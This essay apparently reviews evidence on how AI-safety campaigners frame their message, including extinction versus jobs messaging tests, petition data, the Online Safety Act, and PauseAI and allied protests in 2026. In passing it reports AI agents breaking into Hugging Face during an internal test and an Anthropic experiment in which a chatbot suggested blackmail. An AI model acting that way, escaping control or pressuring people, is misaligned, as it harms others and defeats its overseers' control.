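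The same message did worst in both studies, but different messages did best. The message about jobs scored highest in the United States and in the middle in Britain. Environmental harm scored highest in Britain, but the American study didn't test it. Trippenbach and colleagues' focus groups also suggest a problem with the jobs message, because people cared deeply about jobs but often thought it was up to them to retrain, rather than up to politicians to act.

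Battiston and colleagues' experiment had a similar result. People who read a pessimistic statement about automation were 12 percentage points more likely to mention job losses when explaining their views on government intervention, but they were no more willing to sign a petition. There is therefore less evidence for starting with jobs than for not starting with extinction.

### Why might the extinction message be weak?

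Trippenbach and colleagues propose three psychological barriers. They acknowledge that they are applying research from other fields and have no direct experimental evidence that any of the three affects how people respond to AI.

The first is that people avoid thinking about their own death. According to terror management theory, a reminder of death makes people protect their self-esteem and cling to what they already believe, so they dismiss the message that reminded them. But in 2022 Richard Klein and colleagues reported that 17 laboratories with 1,550 participants had failed to reproduce one of the theory's classic findings. Trippenbach and colleagues also say that *The Day After*, a 1983 television film about nuclear war, successfully mobilised the public. They explain this exception by saying viewers knew about Hiroshima and many remembered the Second World War. This may explain why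 nuclear war felt real, but not why viewers didn't recoil from the thought of dying in one.

The second barrier is that people underestimate exponential growth. If the length of software tasks that AI can complete keeps doubling every seven months, the rate METR found, AI will complete tasks about 380 times as long in five years. Someone who expects every seven months to add the same amount will predict tasks only about ten times as long. People who make this mistake will find it hard to believe that AI could become dangerous within a few years. But most Americans already think AI is developing too fast, and a campaigner can explain loss of control without mentioning growth rates.

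The third barrier is that people can't connect extinction by AI to their lives. Psychologists have found that people remember information better when they can relate it to themselves. Nobody has experienced an AI takeover, but a parent can easily imagine a teenager confiding in a chatbot. Trippenbach and colleagues found that Google searches for "AI regulation" stayed near zero until late August 2025, when the press reported that a boy, Adam Raine, had killed himself after long conversations with ChatGPT. This is the most convincing of the three barriers, although the research behind it is mostly about memory rather than political action.

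*Extinction risk is not the right first sentence* suggests a fourth possibility, that a story in which everyone dies leaves readers with nobody to rescue and makes them feel powerless. Research on climate change gives this idea some support. In *A megastudy of behavioral interventions*, Goldwert, Constantino and colleagues (2026) tested 17 ways of encouraging climate advocacy on 31,324 Americans. The most consistently effective one combined examples of successful campaigns with the message that taking part would make people happier. It increased advocacy by up to 10 percentage points. A message that more and more Americans were angry about climate inaction was less consistently effective, despite what Social Change Lab found about anger.

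Fear doesn't always put people off either. Anglia Ruskin University's *Climate policy support linked to emotions* reports that, in a study of 418 people in Britain, those who felt fearful were more likely to support climate policies, while those who felt dread were less likely to. The researchers measured how people already felt rather than frightening them, so the link may not be causal. FrameWorks Institute's *Framing the Social Implications of AI* (2026) similarly advises communicators to move away from stories of inevitable harm.

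Extinction messages may therefore do badly partly because they rarely include anything a reader could do. Researchers could test this by adding the same realistic account of what campaigning can achieve to an extinction message and a jobs message. If the gap between them shrank, campaigners would have more reason to add such an account to their extinction warnings instead of switching to another subject. However, AI campaigners have fewer victories to describe than climate campaigners do.

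### Does talk of extinction crowd out other worries?

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested the objection that warnings of catastrophe draw attention away from present harms. They ran three preregistered experiments with 10,800 people, mostly American and some British. Depending on their group, participants read five headlines with opening sentences about catastrophe, present harms such as bias and misinformation, or AI's benefits. A control group read none. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of *The New York Times* so that the texts would differ in topic but not in writing quality.

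The catastrophe headlines raised people's ratings of AI's ability to cause a catastrophe by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and by 0.25 in the third, but people stayed more worried about present harms than about catastrophe throughout. The only sign that the headlines distracted from present harms came in the second experiment, where people who had read about catastrophe rated the impact of those harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. Hoes and Gilardi had preregistered 69 hypotheses, and even if none were true, about three would pass the usual 5% test by chance. After they corrected for this, the result fell just short of significance, and it did not recur in the larger third experiment.

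These experiments don't contradict the two message tests, because Hoes and Gilardi were studying worry rather than action. A headline can make people more worried about extinction without making them act. Hoes and Gilardi also measured petition signing, but the main text of their article doesn't report the results.

A few headlines also can't show the effect of years of coverage. Newspapers have limited space and regulators have limited staff, so stories about extinction could displace other subjects there even if readers can worry about both. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) makes this point about funding, expertise and the attention of regulators. In the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, Hoes says only that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of present ones. In practice,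 campaigners can talk about both without much fear that one message will cancel the other.

### What favours the extinction message?

Social Change Lab and Trippenbach and colleagues ran their tests before AI agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026. Trippenbach and colleagues point out that people judge an event to be more likely when they can easily think of an example of it. In 2025 most examples of AI escaping control came from films, but there are now real ones, which may have weakened the third barrier.

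Soon afterwards, the messaging firm Engagious tested arguments for AI safety rules on groups of conservative and liberal men and women. Participants turned a dial up or down as they listened to show which sentences they liked. *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes a sequence that worked with both sexes and both ideologies. It begins with present problems such as jobs, data centres and harm to children, moves on to the Hugging Face break-in, and ends with future catastrophe. This suggests that warnings of catastrophe can work at the end of a message even if they fail at the start. But the focus groups were not a representative sample, and the test measured whether participants liked the sentences, not whether they would act on them.

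People do sometimes respond to warnings about extinction alone. More than 200,000 have signed ControlAI's *Sign our open statement*, which opens with the claim that AI "threatens human extinction" and calls for binding rules. This shows that the message can attract signatures, but nobody knows whether a version about jobs would have attracted more. According to Fortune (2026), Jacob Coxon's resignation and warning in September 2026 spread far more widely than the 2024 departure of Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's co-founder and chief scientist. The break-ins or Coxon's blunter language may explain the difference, and a message can spread widely without persuading anyone to join anything.

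Average persuasiveness may also be the wrong measure. A politician may respond to a broad change in opinion, but an organiser needs a few thousand people who will give up their evenings. If one message persuades 20% of readers to click a link and another persuades 2% to come to a meeting every month, the second is more useful to a new movement, even though it would score far lower in a trial that counts clicks. Many people who already work on AI safety joined because of the extinction argument. Trippenbach and colleagues reply that these people are unusual, and that much of the population may be unable to engage with that argument. Both claims can be true, and together they would favour using extinction to recruit organisers and nearer harms to persuade everyone else.

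### What does a petition click show?

Actual signatures are better evidence than stated intentions of which messages move people to act. Few of Battiston and colleagues' respondents who promised to sign a petition did so. The pessimistic petition was slightly more popular than the balanced one among people who said they would sign, but the balanced petition got 52% of actual signatures and the pessimistic one 36%.

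A click still takes only a few seconds, and the feeling behind it may soon fade. When Battiston and colleagues questioned 2,991 of their respondents again about two months later, the political statements no longer had any detectable effect on which policies people wanted. Social Change Lab's participants may likewise have forgotten what they read by the following week. Kirk Kristofferson, Katherine White and John Peloza found in 2014 that people who made a small gesture of support for a cause in private were later more willing to give it real help than people who had done so in public, perhaps because the public supporters had already shown others that they cared. A signature in an anonymous survey may therefore lead to more real help than one that people post online.

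Anger seems to help a petition spread but not to get more people to sign it. *Moral outrage predicts the virality of petitions for change on social media* examined almost 1.3 million posts on X that linked to 24,785 petitions. Petitions that came with more outrage spread more widely but did not get more signatures.

The petition's demand also matters. The petition in the British experiment called for AI regulation in general, so a person could sign it because data centres use a lot of water, without agreeing to limits on recursive self-improvement. That person might lose interest once companies have to recycle the water.

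Researchers rely on clicks because few people do things that take more effort. If 1% of people who read one message would attend a meeting months later, compared with 1.5% of people who read a better one, researchers would need about 7,700 people per message to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Comparing eight messages would take more than 60,000 people. Letters are a reasonable compromise. Goldwert and colleagues asked participants to write to their representatives and delivered the letters. Writing a letter takes more effort than clicking, and the letter reaches somebody who can act on it.

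### Should campaigners start with nearer harms?

*AI in on the march* (Rogers, Ostarek and Nadel, 2025) describes a movement divided between people working on present harms and people who put extinction first. Trippenbach and colleagues want to start with present harms. They argue that public anger over chatbots and suicide, for example, could lead to compulsory safety tests, independent audits, liability and whistleblower protection, all of which could later be used against catastrophic risks. Environmental policy grew in a similar way, out of separate campaigns on air quality, wildlife and energy.

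Campaigners who put extinction first fear that focusing on other complaints would win the wrong laws. Trippenbach and colleagues also warn that a campaign could stall after winning only age limits for chatbots or symbolic bans, which might calm the public without making AI easier to control. Whether that happens depends on which remedy each complaint leads to.

| Complaint | Law it might produce | Effect on loss of control |
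|---|---|---|
| Chatbots harm children | Age checks | None |
| Chatbots harm children | Independent tests before release | Some, if testers also look for dangerous abilities |
| AI takes jobs | Retraining or a tax on automation | Little |
| A data centre raises local bills | A local ban | Little, since companies can build elsewhere |
| AI agents hack other companies | Monitoring and testing of models inside the labs | Direct |

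Transformer credits the climate movement with making a global problem tangible by linking it to immediate harms such as traffic pollution. That movement had an easier task, because taking cars off the road reduces both the soot that harms children's lungs and the carbon dioxide that warms the planet. By contrast, protecting workers from automation does not make AI systems easier to control. AI campaigners who start from immediate harms would have to choose complaints whose remedies also reduce the risk of losing control of AI, and the most popular complaint may not be one of them.

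### What happened with Britain's Online Safety Act?

The Online Safety Act is the favourite precedent of people who want to start small. Molly Russell, a 14-year-old from London, killed herself in 2017 after seeing a large amount of material about suicide and self-harm online. Her father began campaigning publicly in 2019, and in 2022 a coroner concluded that "the negative effects of online content" had contributed to her death. Parliament passed the Act the following year. It makes online platforms assess and reduce risks to their users, and lets the regulator, Ofcom, fine them up to 10% of their worldwide revenue.

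The Act has survived strong opposition and been expanded. More than half a million people signed a petition to repeal it, and Reform UK calls the Act censorship, but Parliament debated repeal and rejected it. *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence* reports that in 2026 the government extended the Act to AI chatbots, after people used Grok, xAI's chatbot, to make intimate fake images, and gave itself a power to restrict children's access to whole categories of service. The essay attributes the Act's resilience to cross-party support for protecting children, which is plausible. The episode also shows that even a large petition can achieve little against such support.

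But each expansion of the Act, to more services and more kinds of harmful material, was meant to protect people who use a product or appear in what it produces. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were taking an internal test and had no users, so stricter rules on chatbots would not have stopped them. Ministers also narrowed the law before it passed. In 2022, after complaints about free speech, they dropped duties concerning legal but harmful material seen by adults, while public concern for children kept the child-protection duties in the bill.

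British ministers have shown little interest in turning narrow rules into a general law on AI. Global Government Forum reports that Liz Kendall, as technology secretary, told a parliamentary committee that there would be no "big all-encompassing bill" and that she preferred to find specific areas that needed regulation. That approach suits campaigners on chatbots and children, but campaigners on loss of control have to argue for their own law.

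California's experience also suggests that a law on catastrophic risk passes only if someone aims directly for it. In 2025 its legislature passed SB 53, on catastrophic risk, and SB 243, on companion chatbots. SB 53 grew out of SB 1047, whose supporters had talked openly about catastrophe, rather than out of the chatbot law. In July 2026 Illinois went further and required yearly independent audits of frontier developers, again in a law written specifically to address catastrophic risk.

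Concern for children may still have helped SB 53 indirectly. When the US Senate considered a ban on state AI laws in 2025, the Republican senator Marsha Blackburn abandoned a compromise she had negotiated, partly because she feared it would let technology companies exploit children. The Senate then removed the ban. If the ban had passed, California might not have been able to enforce SB 53. People worried about children and those worried about extinction both needed states to keep the power to legislate, and neither group had to adopt the other's message.

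Starting with nearer harms is also slow. The Online Safety Act's main duties to protect children took effect in July 2025, six and a half years after Molly Russell's father went public. On Amodei's timetable, campaigners don't have time to win a narrow law and then broaden it. They would have to ask for tests of internal models from the start, whatever they say first to get people's attention.

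## What has the movement done so far?

PauseAI held its largest march so far in central London on 21 November 2026, drawing about 1,000 people by the highest count. Campaigners have won legislators' signatures, a debate in the British Parliament and allies on the American left and right. But their protests have not yet produced a law that limits how fast companies may develop AI.

### Who takes part, and what do they want?

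PauseAI began in 2023, when Joep Meindertsma, a Dutch software entrepreneur, opened an online chat server for people worried about AI. Its national groups share a charter and campaign for a pause treaty. PauseAI US is independent and works with the others only informally, according to the British group's review, *One year of PauseAI UK*.

Many of PauseAI's British members had never campaigned before. Huck's *The people fighting back against an AI future* describes Laiba Rehman, who put her astrophysics studies in Leicester on hold because she thinks AI could cause human extinction within two years. She helped organise an emergency protest after Jacob Coxon's resignation in September.

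Stop the AI Race, organised by the filmmaker Michaël Trazzi, has a narrower demand. It wants the head of every major lab to promise publicly to pause if every other major lab credibly does the same. This answers the companies' usual objection that slowing down on their own would only help their rivals. Sloan (2026), in *Report from the march to Stop the AI Race*, called the demand elegant and wrote that a march against AI in general would have had no appeal.

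StopAI is more confrontational. It wants a permanent ban on AI that matches people at most mental work, and its members have blocked the doors of OpenAI's office. UnHerd's *Inside the AI resistance* (2026) reports that a co-founder, Guido Reichstadter, lived on vitamins and electrolytes for 30 days during a hunger strike against Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Several news outlets covered the strike, but neither company responded.

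ControlAI briefs politicians and also pays popular YouTube channels to explain the danger. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Inside a growing movement warning AI could turn on humanity* reports that all the videos on ControlAI's own channel in 2025 and 2026 had received just over 8,000 views in total. One paid collaboration got 1.6 million views, and a sponsored episode of the science programme *SciShow* got 1.8 million. The Future of Life Institute has funded 30 projects to make similar material.

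Views measure reach rather than agreement. Hank Green, who made the *SciShow* episode, told the newspaper that he leans towards thinking it "silly to think AI would kill us". Sensational titles also attract viewers. Drew Spartz, who runs a channel about AI safety, made a video about an Anthropic experiment in which a chatbot suggested it could resort to blackmail. The video flopped at first, but it reached 10 million views after Spartz replaced "blackmail" in the title with "murder", based on a detail in Anthropic's paper.

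Other groups put more weight on present harms. Pull the Plug, a British group, campaigns against misinformation, surveillance and environmental damage. In *Sign Up to March Against The Machines*, the group asks for regulation and democratic oversight rather than a pause. In the United States, climate activists, civil rights leaders and national unions launched Irreplaceable in August 2026, according to KQED's *'Freeze AI Now'* (2026). The group wants to freeze AI development while Congress writes rules.

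Irreplaceable's *National Walkout to Freeze AI* names 18 partner organisations, including Stop the AI Race, the consumer group Public Citizen, National Nurses United and the Sunrise Movement, a group of young climate activists. Another partner is Evitable, which the AI researcher David Krueger founded to organise the public against the race to superintelligence. Irreplaceable's appeal quotes AI researchers on extinction and also cites lost jobs, climate damage and surveillance.

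The movement's widest coalition formed in March 2026 around *The Pro-Human AI Declaration*, which more than 40 organisations have endorsed. They include PauseAI, ControlAI and Evitable, as well as the American Federation of Teachers, the actors' union SAG-AFTRA, the Congress of Christian Leaders and the Progressive Democrats of America. The declaration's priorities include keeping humans in charge and making AI companies accountable. Groups this different probably could not have agreed on anything much more specific, and endorsing the declaration does not oblige them to send their members to marches.

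The movement's money comes from a few rich donors, small gifts and membership organisations. The Future of Life Institute received most of its wealth in 2021, when Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the Ethereum cryptocurrency network, gave it tokens then worth about $665 million. The most influential donors to AI safety as a whole include Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and Jaan Tallinn, an early Skype employee. The Philadelphia Inquirer notes that both invested early in Anthropic.

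### How many people have turned out?

Most figures for AI protests are rough, because reporters rarely count small crowds carefully. These were the main protests of 2026.

| Date | Place | Organisers | Reported turnout |
|---|---|---|---|
| 28 February | London | PauseAI UK, Pull the Plug and others | About 300 |
| March | San Francisco | Stop the AI Race | A few dozen to a couple of hundred |
| 11 July | San Francisco | Stop the AI Race | Hundreds |
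| 15 September | London | PauseAI UK | No count |
| 17 September | San Francisco | Stop the AI Race | About two dozen |
| 20 October | 50 US cities and campuses | Irreplaceable | About two dozen at OpenAI's office, no national count |
| 21 November | London | PauseAI | "Hundreds" or about 1,000 |
| 5 December | London | Pull the Plug, Extinction Rebellion | Hundreds |

The February march passed the offices of OpenAI, Google and Meta. PauseAI (2026) counted more than 300 people and called the march the largest protest ever to focus specifically on AI. PauseAI and Pull the Plug brought roughly equal numbers of people. Transformer's *'Scream if you want to move slower!'* quotes PauseAI's chief executive, Maxime Fournes, telling the crowd, "We do not agree on everything".

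In San Francisco, crowds seem to have grown between March and July. *Photos* (Hunter, 2026) reported hundreds of people outside the offices of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind on 11 July. Hugging Face announced the break-in five days later, so that news can't have caused the growth.

Coxon's resignation in September brought PauseAI far more recruits than any protest had. Foot's *Extinction fear boost for Pause AI* (2026) reports that tens of thousands of people signed up within days. Joseph Miller, who directs the British group, recalled that only two people had come to its first protest in 2023. The group demonstrated outside Downing Street on 15 September. IBTimes UK's *'10% Chance of Extinction'* (2026) reports that campaigners there demanded stronger safeguards.

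Few of these recruits went on to march. Two days later, about two dozen people protested outside a large technology conference (Torrez, 2026, *'Stop the AI Race' rally outside Dreamforce in San Francisco*). Even if everyone at PauseAI's November march had joined in September, they would have made up at most about one in twenty of those who signed up.

Irreplaceable's walkout on 20 October reached many more places, with 50 sites nationwide. If each site had drawn as many people as OpenAI's office did, about 1,200 would have taken part, though some rallies may have been much larger. The walkout was on a Tuesday, when most people were at work. Irreplaceable cited as its model the 1982 march in which a million people called for a nuclear freeze, though the freeze never happened.

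Reports differ on the size of PauseAI's march on 21 November. Mills (2026), in *Extinction Rebellion Targets Downing Street Over AI*, puts it at around 1,000, while Haberler's *Londra'da yüzlerce eylemci yapay zeka düzenlemesi için Downing Sokağı'na yürüdü* (2026), a Turkish report, says "hundreds". The difference affects whether the march fits the claim in *One year of PauseAI UK* that attendance has doubled about every seven months. At that rate, attendance would have grown from 300 in February to about 700 by late November, so a crowd of 1,000 would mean faster growth than claimed and one of 500 slower.

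PauseAI UK hopes that a serious but survivable AI disaster will one day bring a million people onto the streets of London. Without such a disaster, attendance would take almost six years to grow from 1,000 to a million if it kept doubling every seven months.

The last large march of the year took place in London on 5 December. Protesters carried giant heads of Elon Musk and Mark Zuckerberg from the BBC to Downing Street and were mainly worried about jobs and inequality, according to Kumar (2026) in *ఏఐ వద్దంటూ రోడ్డెక్కిన జనం*. Mills adds that they demanded state controls on the growth of data centres.

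A much bigger march, planned for Washington, does not appear to have taken place. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* asks people to pledge to attend its March to Stop Superintelligence, but the organisers will set a date only if 100,000 people pledge. They argue that a small march can send the wrong message. By late May 2026 they had 1,056 pledges, and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) still describes the march as conditional.

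That condition protects them from an embarrassingly small turnout, but it also keeps supporters from meeting. The Tea Party's early rallies helped mainly by bringing together people who went on organising. The pledge's wording may also put people off. One reader of *Conditional Kickstarter for the "Don't Build It" March* pledged despite disagreeing with the book's claim that superintelligence would kill everyone, but suspected that others who opposed building it without accepting that claim would stay away.

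### Are data centre campaigns part of the same movement?

Local opponents of data centres have stopped far more than people marching against superintelligence have. Data Center Watch, a project of the AI security company 10a Labs, counted 142 opposition groups in 24 US states by March 2025. By then, projects worth $18 billion had failed and others worth $46 billion had been delayed amid local opposition. For the three months to June 2025 alone, it put the value of blocked and delayed projects at $98 billion. These combined totals exaggerate what residents have prevented, because delayed projects may still go ahead. Opponents also won nearly all the local ballot measures on data centres in November 2026.

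The two causes share some organisers and slogans. Protesters at OpenAI's office in October carried signs reading "Water For People, Not Data Centers", and the environmental group Food & Water Watch was a partner in the walkout. Alex McCoy of Humans First told Transformer that data centres, jobs and surveillance are "symptoms" of a few unaccountable billionaires gathering power. On this view, people who fight a data centre and people who fear extinction are opposing the same billionaires.

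However, the two movements would be satisfied by different things. A company could win over many residents by paying for its own power lines and recycling its water, and still train a dangerous model there. PauseAI keeps its distance from general anti-AI groups partly for this reason. Blocking data centres could slow AI somewhat by making computing power scarcer, but it could also push construction into countries where inspectors would find it harder to enforce a treaty. The two are better described as allies than as one movement, and PauseAI cannot count the ballot victories as its own.

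### What has the movement achieved?

PauseAI UK's best claim to influence concerns Google DeepMind. In August 2025 the group published an open letter, signed by 63 British politicians, accusing the company of breaking its safety commitments. Google had not let Britain's AI Security Institute test Gemini 2.5 Pro before its release. A couple of months after the letter, Google gave the institute early access to Gemini 3 Pro. The pressure may well have helped, but *TIME* had also exposed the problem and the institute had its own reasons to ask for access, so the timing alone does not show how much each contributed.

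The British group can more clearly take credit for a parliamentary debate in December 2025. It proposed the debate, helped organise it, sent every MP a briefing and drafted some of the speeches. Such debates do not make law. In Brussels two months later, PauseAI brought together campaigners and members of the European Parliament. Brando Benifei, who had helped steer the EU's AI Act through the Parliament, argued there that the code of practice could be extended to AI that companies use internally. That would cover agents like the ones that attacked Hugging Face, but it was only a suggestion.

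The movement's clearest political results so far are the signatures ControlAI collected from British legislators and the bill it drafted for Alex Sobel, but these owe more to briefings than to protests. Ministers also seem to be listening to people who develop AI. On the day of PauseAI's September protest at Downing Street, the prime minister's deputy, Louise Haigh, said the government needed to "heed the warnings" of people "at the forefront" of developing AI.

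American campaigners have influenced bills more than laws. Transformer reports that Nate Soares and Eliezer Yudkowsky met Senator Bernie Sanders in Berkeley in February 2026. In September, Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced their bill to ban superintelligence. The meeting may have encouraged Sanders, but he had already called for a national moratorium on data centres in December 2025. Barrett (2026) reports in *Bernie Sanders and Steve Bannon find rare common ground* that both men thought Washington was moving too slowly on AI. Bannon had signed the *Statement on Superintelligence* in 2025, so the 2026 marches cannot explain his position.

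The marches cannot explain California's SB 53, because the governor signed it five months before any march drew 300 people. Stop the AI Race has come closer to its goal than its crowd sizes suggest, since the heads of several leading labs endorsed a slower pace in September. But Amodei attributed his change of mind to faster progress and the Hugging Face break-in, and he still opposes a pause. No protest group has gotten every lab to make the promise it asked for.

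The movement has also gone to court. On 12 November 2026, non-profits including Public Citizen filed a lawsuit in San Francisco against OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division, asking the court to block further development of the most advanced models. Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026) reports that the plaintiffs rely on California's laws against unfair business practices and cite the companies' own warnings.

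California normally requires private plaintiffs in such cases to show that they lost money or property. In 2023 its Supreme Court ruled that an organisation can meet this test by showing that it diverted staff time to fight the challenged practice, which may help the non-profits get their case heard. Persuading a judge to halt an entire field of research would be much harder. The lawsuit has not yet produced a result, but executives may have to explain under oath why they are building something they call so dangerous.

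### The attack on Sam Altman's home

After the petrol bomb attack on Altman's house in the early hours of 10 April 2026, police arrested the suspect outside OpenAI's headquarters, where he was allegedly trying to break in. They reportedly found a document listing the names and home addresses of other AI executives. Within two days they also arrested two people for shooting at the house, who reportedly had no connection to the first suspect.

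*Pause AI and Stop AI* (Goldman, 2026) describes how the attack drew scrutiny to PauseAI US and StopAI. The suspect had posted on the public server of PauseAI, which called violence "antithetical to everything we stand for". StopAI had faced a similar problem in November 2025, when OpenAI told staff in San Francisco to stay indoors after a reported threat from a man once associated with the group. StopAI said it was committed to non-violence.

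OpenAI's head of global affairs, Chris Lehane, blamed the petrol bomb on incendiary rhetoric from "doomers". An online account in the suspect's name had discussed *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, so the movement's ideas may have influenced him. But the book calls for governments to stop superintelligence by treaty. Transformer also points out that decades of warnings about climate change have not led to comparable attacks on oil executives.

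Some campaigners have been careless. The Center for AI Safety parted with its new director of public engagement, John Sherman, a little over two weeks after hiring him. Transformer reports that clips had surfaced in which he told podcast listeners that people should respond to the AI race by burning down the labs. Sherman said he regretted the wording.

The public reaction to the attack on Altman's home was also troubling. People working on AI safety condemned it, but many Reddit and Instagram users made approving jokes. A movement that recruits widely among people angry with technology companies will meet some who share that attitude. The attack did not visibly reduce turnout. The San Francisco march in July was probably larger than the one in March, though more people might have come if the attack had not happened.

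### Rival marches and a shortage of money

PauseAI and Pull the Plug marched together in February, but by the end of the year they were leading separate marches, two weeks apart and along much the same route. They may just have wanted different dates. Separate marches let PauseAI focus on superintelligence and Pull the Plug on present harms, but each crowd was smaller than a joint one might have been.

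A speaker at another protest thought most of the crowd already believed AI was likely to kill everyone, according to *Reflections on the largest AI safety protest in US history*. If that is typical, PauseAI and Stop the AI Race have organised people who were already convinced but have had less success recruiting others.

Money has been short throughout. PauseAI told donors in mid-2026 that its funds would run out in October, and that it needed at least $300,000 a year to keep its executive team. Its British group costs about £100,000 a year and had no guaranteed funding after June. An appeal to individual donors initially raised about £5,000, enough for less than three weeks. PauseAI still held its largest march in November.

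Donors have given more to people who make videos than to groups like PauseAI. The Future of Life Institute planned to spend $100,000 a month on AI safety content. That is $1.2 million a year, twice what PauseAI spent in its first three years. A sponsored video can reach a million people within weeks. A local group may take a year to find 20 reliable volunteers, but they can visit their MP.

### Are wealthy donors manufacturing the protests?

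David Sacks, who has advised Trump on AI, says a $1 billion campaign created the public's distrust of AI. Fortune (2025) reports that he blamed billionaires in effective altruism, a movement that uses evidence and calculation to decide how to do the most good. He cited Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a researcher who has documented hundreds of groups that favour strict regulation or a moratorium and argues that much of their money comes from a small group of donors.

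Critics have made the same charge against the street protests. In *Manufactured AI Panic Hits the Streets, Complete With T-Shirts, Marching Robots*, Welborn (2026) shared an article arguing that the protesters' custom T-shirts and carefully prepared message in September suggested the movement was not grassroots. The Daily Wire's *Left-Wing Foreign Billionaires Fund Groups Trying To Cripple AI Infrastructure* cites the American Energy Institute's claim that groups opposing data centres received more than $39 million from foreign billionaires.

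Weiss-Blatt is right that a few donors have been very important. The Philadelphia Inquirer reports that wealthy supporters spent hundreds of millions of dollars over a decade to persuade elite institutions to take existential risk seriously. But most of that money went to research, policy work and training, and very little reached PauseAI. PauseAI has spent less than $600,000 in total, which is under 0.1% of the billion dollars Sacks described. A small group can afford printed T-shirts, and a billion-dollar campaign to fill the streets would probably have attracted more than two dozen people.

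The charge fits the paid videos better. Viewers who miss the notice that ControlAI paid for an episode may think the presenter took up the subject of extinction unprompted. But sponsorship cannot explain why most Americans think AI is developing too fast, or why residents with no interest in superintelligence vote against data centres. Industry donors also pay for political campaigns, and Sacks has launched his own AI super PAC.

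Some critics suspect that the donors' aim is to help Anthropic, because strict rules might burden its rivals more. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI employee who has criticised its safety practices, denies that campaigners are warning about AI to help the labs. But he sees "a real risk" that many campaigners are too close to AI companies to propose measures that would really hurt those companies. PauseAI and StopAI are less open to that criticism, since a halt would hurt Anthropic as much as its rivals.
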